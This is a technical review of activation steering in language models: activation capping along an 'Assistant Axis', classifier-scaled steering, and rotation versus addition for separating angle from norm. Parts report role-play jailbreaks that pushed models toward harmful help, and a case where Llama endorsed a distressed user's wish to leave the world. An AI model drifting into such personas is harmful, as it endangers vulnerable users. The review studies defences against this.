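Activation capping sets a minimum projection instead of an exact one. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed it in *The Assistant Axis* to stop chat models from drifting away from their usual helpful character. They had models answer questions normally and while playing 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and pirate. They then subtracted the average role-playing activation from the average normal one to get a direction, the Assistant Axis. A higher projection onto this axis means a more Assistant-like activation.

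With v for the axis rescaled to length one and τ for the threshold, capping changes h into

h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the projection is at or above τ, the minimum is 0 and h doesn't change. If the projection is below τ, the formula adds (τ − h·v)v to h, which raises the projection to τ. If v didn't have unit length, the new projection wouldn't equal τ.

To find the normal range, Lu and colleagues projected 912,000 responses onto the axis, some from the default Assistant and the rest from other characters. They tried thresholds at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability.

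The percentiles probably count down from the Assistant end. The paper calls the 1st percentile stricter than the 25th, but a threshold with only 1% of responses below it would be looser. The paper also places the Assistant's average near the 25th percentile, although the Assistant is close to the extreme end of the range of characters. If this reading is right, about three-quarters of the calibration responses would fall below the 25th-percentile threshold. Counting the 25th percentile from the low end would set a much weaker cap.

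If the threshold is near the Assistant's average, many ordinary responses should fall slightly below it. Capping therefore probably makes small changes to normal text, although Anthropic describes it as acting only when activations leave the normal range. The calibration data appear to be averages over whole responses, while the cap acts on every token. Individual tokens vary more than averages, so even a response with a typical average will contain tokens whose activations the cap changes.

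The researchers tested capping in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had to cap several layers at once to get useful effects:

| Model | Capped layers | Relative depth | Best percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 46 to 53 of 64 | 72–83% | 25th |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 to 71 of 80 | 70–89% | 25th |

Capping several layers doesn't have the same cumulative effect as adding a vector at each of them. If one cap restores the projection and the next layer preserves it, the next cap adds little.

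With these settings, harmful responses fell by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the model to play a character willing to help with harmful requests. Anthropic's summary puts the reduction at roughly 50%. Performance held up on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Many jailbreaks still worked. Without capping, they succeeded 65% to 89% of the time in the three models the researchers studied, so a 60% reduction would leave a rate of about 26% to 35%.

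The researchers chose the layers and percentile using these same tests, so the results may be slightly optimistic. They also replayed several longer conversations with capping. In one, Llama had endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. The capped model recognized signs of serious distress and encouraged the user to seek contact with other people.

### Adding a fixed amount, setting a target and capping

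Suppose two prompts have activations with projections of 1 and 6, and 6 is typical of the desired behavior. Adding 5 units leaves them at 6 and 11, so the second prompt ends up well past the typical value. A target of 6 adds 5 units to the first and nothing to the second. A cap with a threshold of 6 does the same, but it treats a third prompt, starting at 9, differently:

| Starting projection | After adding 5 | After setting a target of 6 | After capping at a minimum of 6 |
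|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 14 | 6 | 9 |

A minimum projection makes sense when too little of a behavior is the problem and a high projection is harmless. An exact target, which resembles clamping a sparse autoencoder feature, works better when the behavior can also be too strong.

Lu and colleagues also tried adding a fixed amount along the Assistant Axis at every token of a middle layer, scaled to the layer's mean norm. This significantly reduced harmful responses too, usually because the model redirected the request toward something harmless. But adding a fixed amount pushes normal activations as far as unusual ones, which is why they developed capping.

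Capping may preserve capability better than fixed additions, but the experiments don't isolate its benefit because they applied fixed additions at one middle layer and caps at 8 or 16 later layers. A fairer test would apply both methods at the same layers and compare capability at equal reductions in harm.

Fixed additions can achieve a similar reduction. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, steered Qwen3-32B with strengths scaled to each language's mean activation norm. Across nine languages, the share of responses giving clear help with a harmful request fell from 51.1% to 22.9% at a strength of 0.75, a 55% reduction. They used a different jailbreak, so this doesn't show that the two methods are equally effective.

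### Does a target carry over?

Researchers have to measure a raw target again at each layer, and a target kept from an earlier layer can steer the wrong way. If the activations in the example became three times as long at a later layer without changing direction, the second projection and the typical value would both rise from 6 to 18. A target still set to 6 would remove 12 units from an activation that needs no change.

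A percentile avoids this problem because researchers can look up the corresponding projection at each layer. The same percentile worked best in Qwen and Llama, at similar relative depths, which is promising. But the experiments covered only four widely spaced percentiles, so the models' best thresholds could still have differed considerably.

The best percentile also depends on the direction. Lu and colleagues repeated the capping experiment along the direction in which the characters varied most, which had a cosine of more than 0.71 with the Assistant Axis at the middle layer. The 25th percentile still generally worked well for Llama, but the 1st worked better for Qwen. The threshold at a given percentile also depends on the calibration data, so for the same model and direction, replacing some of the role-playing responses with ordinary Assistant responses would raise the 25th-percentile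 threshold.

A more serious difficulty is that a projection can change for reasons unrelated to the behavior, such as the language of the conversation. Yoo and colleagues compared Qwen's normal responses in 31 languages with thresholds calibrated in English, at the same eight layers. The average projection was above the threshold only in English. In the other 30 languages, capping would move the model's ordinary activations, generally furthest in languages with little text on the web.

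Some of the gap may come from activation size, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model is less of an Assistant in those languages. The average activation was also shorter in languages with less text, and a shorter vector has a smaller projection at the same angle. A target angle would correct for length, but the directions differed too. The researchers measured projections, not the capped model's answers, so the effect of capping on behavior is unknown. It could make the model safer, less natural or both.

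The English direction carried over to other languages better than the English threshold. Steering away from the Assistant with each language's own axis increased harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering with the English axis. A practical solution would be to keep the English direction and calibrate the threshold separately in each language, though whether the same percentile works in all of them still needs to be tested.

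The topic of a conversation may also shift the projection. Lu and colleagues found that the content of a user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next response's projection. Requests for practical instructions kept it high, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's inner life lowered it. Some of this is probably a real change in character, since low projections also predicted more harmful answers later, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, so a cap affects both in the same way, even though the demon was more likely to help with harmful requests.

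Finally, a natural projection may not be enough to change behavior. It was not enough for some of the instructions to include a word, and more clearly not when Shih and colleagues shortened their function vectors to the size of a natural difference. Raising the target can help, but then someone has to search for the right value again.

### Steering more when a classifier detects the behavior

Another way to adapt to each input is to decide how much steering it needs with a separate classifier. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, trained one at each steered layer to distinguish 32 toxic sentences from 32 harmless ones. With an ordinary steering vector v, their method changes h into

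h + g·λ·v, with g = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

The weights w and b come from training, and g is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the activation is toxic. At g = 0.02, a token gets 2% of the full steering strength λ, and at g = 0.9 it gets 90%.

Unlike a target projection, this formula doesn't fix an end point, because once the classifier is nearly certain, a more toxic activation gets hardly any additional steering. The advantage is that w can differ from v. If the language or topic shifts an activation along v, the classifier can in principle learn to ignore that shift. However, it can also learn other irrelevant differences, especially from so few sentences.

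The researchers tested the classifier with several steering methods, which they applied to the outputs of attention sublayers. They also tested MERA, an earlier method that resembles a target projection because it moves an activation in proportion to its distance from a classifier's boundary. The table shows the toxicity of the generated text. For each method, they chose the setting with the lowest toxicity among those that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%.

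| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| Inference-Time Intervention with classifier | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Contrastive activation addition with classifier | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

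The classifier improved both fixed methods in all three models. Since the fixed and adaptive versions had the same limits on lost capability, this is good evidence that adapting strength to the input can reduce the capability lost to steering. MERA also did better than Inference-Time Intervention in every model, which suggests that accounting for the starting point helps.

But the classifier doesn't set the overall strength, so Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues still had to search for λ over values from 0 to 10. If the classifier can't distinguish toxic from non-toxic text at all, its output should stay near 0.5, and the method becomes a fixed multiplier at half strength.

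## Separating angle from norm: six steering rules on seven models

Adding a steering vector turns an activation toward the steering direction and also changes its norm. A single coefficient controls both changes, whether it is a fixed multiplier or a fraction of the activation's norm. Some researchers instead rotate activations, which changes their angle but not their norm.

From here on, c is the starting cosine between an activation and the steering direction, also known as its angular concept score. Adding a vector of relative strength r multiplies the norm by

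√(1 + 2rc + r²)

If the activation is perpendicular to the steering direction (c = 0), a relative strength of 0.5 lengthens it by 12%, and a relative strength of 1 by 41%. An activation that points away from the steering direction can get shorter. At c = −0.5, for example, a relative strength of 0.5 shortens it by 13%.

### Three rotation methods

Angular Steering, which Vu and Nguyen introduced in 2025, rotates activations within a fixed plane. They compute a difference of means at every layer and use the one most similar to the others as the plane's first axis, b₁. The second axis, b₂, is perpendicular to the first and captures the main way in which these vectors vary between layers. If p is the part of an activation h that lies in the plane, rotating it to an angle θ gives

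h − p + ‖p‖·(cos θ·b₁ + sin θ·b₂)

The part of h in the plane keeps its length and the rest of h doesn't change, so the norm of h stays the same. But θ describes only the part in the plane. If that part has a tenth of h's norm, the cosine between h and b₁ can't exceed 0.1 at any θ.

Vu and Nguyen chose rotation because growing norms make coefficients hard to tune from layer to layer, and because normalization makes direction matter more than length. The code rotates the normalized copy that each attention and MLP sublayer reads, not the residual stream itself.

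*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) rotates the residual stream directly toward the steering direction. If the angle between the two is θ, a setting of t reduces it to (1 − t)·θ. For an activation perpendicular to the steering direction, t = 0.5 leaves an angle of 45°, the same angle that results from adding a steering vector as long as the activation.

A gate calculates t separately for each token:

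t = α·(δ − β)/(1 − β), with δ = −tanh(κ·c)

If δ is at or below the threshold β, the token doesn't change. The maximum rotation depends on α, and κ controls how sharply the gate responds to the starting cosine. With α = 0.5, β = −0.05 and κ = 20, a token at c = −0.1 rotates 48% of the way to the steering direction, while a token at c = 0.01 doesn't rotate.

You et al. object that adding a steering vector changes the norm of each token's activation by an amount that depends on the activation's initial cosine similarity with the vector. They also measured activation norms in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions. The average norms for the two groups differed by less than 1% at every layer, so they concluded that truthfulness must be encoded in the activation's direction.

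*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) rotates activations in the same kind of plane as Angular Steering, but only at layers where the average projections of the positive and negative examples have opposite signs. It rotates every activation by the same amount, whereas Angular Steering rotates them all to the same final angle.

They mistakenly argue that Angular Steering's formula fails to preserve the norm. They prove that the formula changes the activation and conclude that the norm must change too, but a rotation changes a vector without changing its length.

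### From a target angle to a coefficient

Addition can turn an activation just as far toward the steering direction u as rotation can, short of perfect alignment. To find the coefficient, split h into a part along u, of length ‖h‖·c, and a perpendicular part, of length ‖h‖·√(1 − c²). Adding a·u changes only the first part. The new activation has a target cosine g when the ratio of the two parts is g/√(1 − g²), so

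(‖h‖·c + a) / (‖h‖·√(1 − c²)) = g/√(1 − g²)

Solving for a gives

a = ‖h‖·(g·√(1 − c²)/√(1 − g²) − c)

When c is 0, this becomes a = ‖h‖·g/√(1 − g²), which is a fixed fraction of the norm:

| Target cosine | Angle to u | Fraction of the norm to add | Increase in norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 73° | 0.31 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.58 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 0.98 | 40% |

Setting the strength as a fraction of each token's norm is therefore an approximate way of setting a target angle. The approximation gets worse as c moves away from 0. This table compares a fixed fraction of 0.58 with the fraction needed to reach a cosine of exactly 0.5:

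| Starting cosine | Cosine after adding 0.58 of the norm | Fraction needed for a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | −0.14 |

Adding a fixed fraction of the norm far overshoots the target on a token that already expresses the concept. If the token's cosine with the vector is already 0.6, the correct step would be to subtract some of the vector. But the error should be small for many vectors. For example, if the readings for Claude's "blissful" vector are cosines, adding the vector at half the activation norm would bring all 64 activities to between 0.43 and 0.47.

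A target cosine also needs no adjustment when norms grow with depth, unlike a raw target projection.

### The six rules

In June 2026, Aparin and Gaintseva published an experiment that varies the angle and the norm separately. They compared six rules, which have plainer names here than in the paper:

| Rule | What it does | Keeps the norm | Same final cosine for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | Adds the same vector to every token | No | No |
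| Rescaled addition | Adds the same vector, then restores each token's norm | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | Adds the amount given by the formula above | No | Yes |
| Rotation by an angle | Turns every token by the same angle | Yes | No |
| Rotation to an angle | Turns every token until its cosine is g | Yes | Yes |
| Scaled rotation | Rotates to an angle, then multiplies the norm by β | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

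They steered the same seven models in which they had measured the spread of norms, again at a single layer 75% of the way through each model. The concepts were truthfulness (from TruthfulQA), toxicity (from CivilComments, a set of online comments) and positive sentiment (from two sets of movie reviews, SST-2 and IMDB). They built each steering direction from 256 pairs of examples and used the same direction for all six rules.

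The target cosines were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For the rules that don't give every token the same cosine, the strength was adjusted until the average cosine matched the target. The measures of damage were perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

The vector length needed to reach a given average cosine varied greatly between models, and Gemma required a much wider search. The rotation angle needed depended less on the scale of the activations. An angle setting is therefore easier to transfer to another model, at least in the sense that it produces a similar geometric change.

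### Concepts are encoded in direction

Before steering, Aparin and Gaintseva tested where the information about each concept lies. They trained linear probes to separate positive from negative examples using the full activation, the activation rescaled to length one, or only the norm. Averaged over the seven models, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Full activation | Rescaled to length one | Norm only |
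|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| CivilComments | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |
| IMDB | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |

Removing the norm changed probe accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points in any model. The norm alone was close to useless, though it may carry slight information about truthfulness, since all seven models scored above 50% on that concept. Even in Gemma, where norms vary widely, they didn't help identify a concept.

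This supports the main assumption behind rotation, that steering should aim to change direction. It doesn't show that the norm must stay fixed. The norm could contain no information about truthfulness and still affect whether the model writes fluent text.

### Keeping the norm fixed at the same angle

Matched addition and rotation to an angle turn each activation to the same direction, so they differ only in the final norm. At low targets, the two performed similarly. At high targets, rotation damaged perplexity and MMLU accuracy much more than matched addition did, although it held the norm constant.

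Scaled rotation tests the same question more directly. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the intended effect as the average improvement in percentage points on the four concept datasets:

| Target cosine | Perplexity, original norm | Perplexity, norm 20% larger | Intended effect, original norm | Intended effect, norm 20% larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
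| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

At a target of 0.7, making the norm 20% larger improved perplexity by a factor of 1.8. This was the best of the four norm settings in every run. The intended effect changed by less than 1.5 points.

However, a model whose perplexity is 84 times normal is still broken. The intended effect at 0.7 was also smaller than at 0.3, so there would be no reason to steer that strongly even if the damage were acceptable. Going from 0.3 to 0.5 added less than a point of intended effect with the original norm and raised perplexity from 1.7 to 8 times normal. The most useful target of the four was probably 0.3, where the choice of norm made almost no difference.

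The norm matters even though the next sublayer normalizes its input, because the sublayer's output is then added to the unnormalized residual stream. Rotating an activation from perpendicular to the steering direction to a cosine of 0.7 with it shrinks the activation's original content to 71% of its length. The outputs of later layers then have more weight relative to that content, and they are probably less reliable because their inputs are distorted.

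Making the norm 20% larger brings the rest of the activation back to 86% of its original length, and matched addition leaves it at 100%. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest a related explanation, that the norm determines how much information a token can hold, so when the length is fixed, a strong concept leaves less room for everything else. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. They also didn't test norms more than 20% larger than the original, and perplexity at the higher targets was still falling at 20%, so the best norm could be larger.

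### When the norm didn't seem to matter

Fixed and rescaled addition had nearly the same effects and damage at all targets. For each activation, the two rules produce the same direction and differ only in the norm. The same is true of matched addition and rotation, so the large gap between those two is hard to reconcile with this result. Perhaps the norm matters more when a rule forces every token to the target, including those that a fixed addition would barely turn.

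Rotating every token by the same angle did much more damage at high targets than rescaled addition, though both preserve the norm. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that how a rule distributes angles across tokens matters more here than whether it preserves the norm.

Attention sinks could be part of the reason. The experiment steered every token position, and a rotation turns an attention sink as far as any other token, whereas a fixed addition hardly affects it. Rotation would therefore have been more disruptive if the perplexity test included the first token of each passage. Repeating the test without steering that token would show how much this contributes.

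The direction of the rest of the activation also matters. In another test, the researchers kept the norm and the cosine fixed but turned the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians (about 11°), and perplexity rose by 22% to 23% on average. Addition and direct rotation toward u avoid this problem because they don't change that direction. Angular Steering does change it, because it also changes the component along its second axis.

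The same target cosine damaged some models more than others. At a target of 0.5 with the original norm, perplexity rose to 19.2 times normal in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with an average of 8.0 times across all seven models. At 0.1, the 70B model was no more sensitive than average. An angle that is safe in one model may therefore be too large in another, even at the same relative depth.

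### The case for restoring the norm

The strongest results in favor of rotation come from You and colleagues, who compared it with contrastive activation addition on TruthfulQA. In the table, accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model ranked the best true answer above every false one. The free-form score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

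| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Llama: free-form score | Qwen2.5 7B: accuracy | Qwen: free-form score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2% | 48.2% | 35.9% | 74.4% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 36.0% | 49.7% | 40.2% | 68.0% |
| Spherical Steering | 50.0% | 54.6% | 48.7% | 77.8% |

Rotation clearly did better, but the methods differ in more than the norm. Spherical Steering uses a gate to skip tokens whose activations already point toward the truthful direction, and it rotates the others by different amounts. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) later ran into the same difficulty. It matched the strength of gated rotations on neutral sentences, but some directions then received more steering than others on the actual task. Without an ungated version, the effect of the gate couldn't be separated from that of rotation.

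You and colleagues turned off the gate in one comparison with addition, at layer 14 of the Llama model. They measured damage by the fall in effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions the activations occupy. At the same fall in rank, multiple-choice accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher with rotation than with addition. This is better evidence for rotation, but the two rules still turned individual tokens' activations by different amounts.

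Their results also show that keeping the norm constant doesn't prevent damage. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, they steered layer 24, the layer Aparin and Gaintseva used in the same model. As α rose from 0.5 to 1, truthful answers increased from 59% to 97%, but informative ones fell from 92% to 12%. The free-form score dropped from 54% to 11%, well below the 36% without steering.

Angular Steering has a similar weakness. Two 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text, although models with 7 billion parameters or more mostly kept their benchmark accuracy. Vu and Nguyen reduced the problem by rotating only the activations that already pointed toward the feature. Both versions keep the norm, so the improvement must have come from steering fewer activations.

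The experiments in *Selective Steering* are weaker evidence about the norm than they appear, because both formulas they compare preserve it. Dang and Ngo tested their formula and Angular Steering's at the same layers and angle, and only theirs had much effect on refusal. They attribute the difference to norm preservation. The more likely reason is that they chose the angle for their own method, which rotates activations by that angle, and then used it in Angular Steering's, which rotates activations to that angle.

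The comparison with addition is also doubtful. Addition reduced Qwen2.5-3B's score on 100 math problems from 0.88 to 0, while selective rotation left it unchanged. But the results for addition are identical to those for ordinary Angular Steering on every measure of refusal in all eight models, so the addition baseline may have been Angular Steering at one angle.

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, in which a norm-preserving rotation handled harmful prompts better than a matched additive update. However, the two updates also moved the activations in different patterns, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the norm either.

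Dalili and colleagues give another reason to restore the norm, which is that it varies little between prompts. They found a spread of 2.5% to 7.3% at the last token in four models. By that standard, addition does little harm at moderate strengths. If an activation starts perpendicular to the steering vector, adding enough of the vector to reach a cosine of 0.3 lengthens the activation by 5%, which is within the natural spread. Reaching 0.7 lengthens it by 40%, far outside the spread, but restoring the norm at that cosine made perplexity worse.

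There is therefore little reason to restore the norm in ordinary residual stream steering, since doing so hardly matters at moderate strengths and seems harmful at high ones. Rotation's advantages probably come from controlling each token's angle and skipping tokens that don't need steering, and matched addition can do both. The case for keeping the norm is stronger when the code steers the normalized copy, as Angular Steering does, because the sublayer then receives the changed length directly.

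### One layer in each model

Aparin and Gaintseva steered only one layer per model, so they didn't test whether the same angle works at other layers. They acknowledge that the best combination of angle and norm may vary with depth. The layer they chose may also have been too late for some models. In Raj's experiments, the best layers for steering Llama and Mistral models were around the middle or earlier, although Raj's vectors targeted other behaviors.

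The benefit of a larger norm could change with depth too. If it comes from giving less weight to the outputs of later layers, it should depend on how many layers remain and how much they add to the residual stream. An activation steered at 25% depth passes through three times as many layers afterward as one steered at 75%. A 20% increase in norm could be too little at 25% depth, or it could suppress useful corrections from later layers.

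When You and colleagues rotated activations at two layers of the Llama model instead of one, the free-form score rose from 52% to 74%, mainly because the answers became more informative. At four layers, multiple-choice accuracy fell from 45% to 41%. The best angle for a single layer may therefore be wrong when the same rotation is also applied at other layers.

The closest test of equal angles at different layers comes from Dang and Ngo. They applied the same rotation to different sets of layers in three models and measured how often it had the intended effect on refusal. It worked on 68% to 85% of prompts at their selected layers, on 28% to 55% when they steered every layer, on at most 24% when they steered only the second half of the layers, and on at most 1% when they steered only the first half. They had chosen the angle to suit the selected layers, which favors those layers in the comparison.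 They also used one direction throughout the model, so steering the early layers may have failed because the direction was wrong there, rather than the angle.
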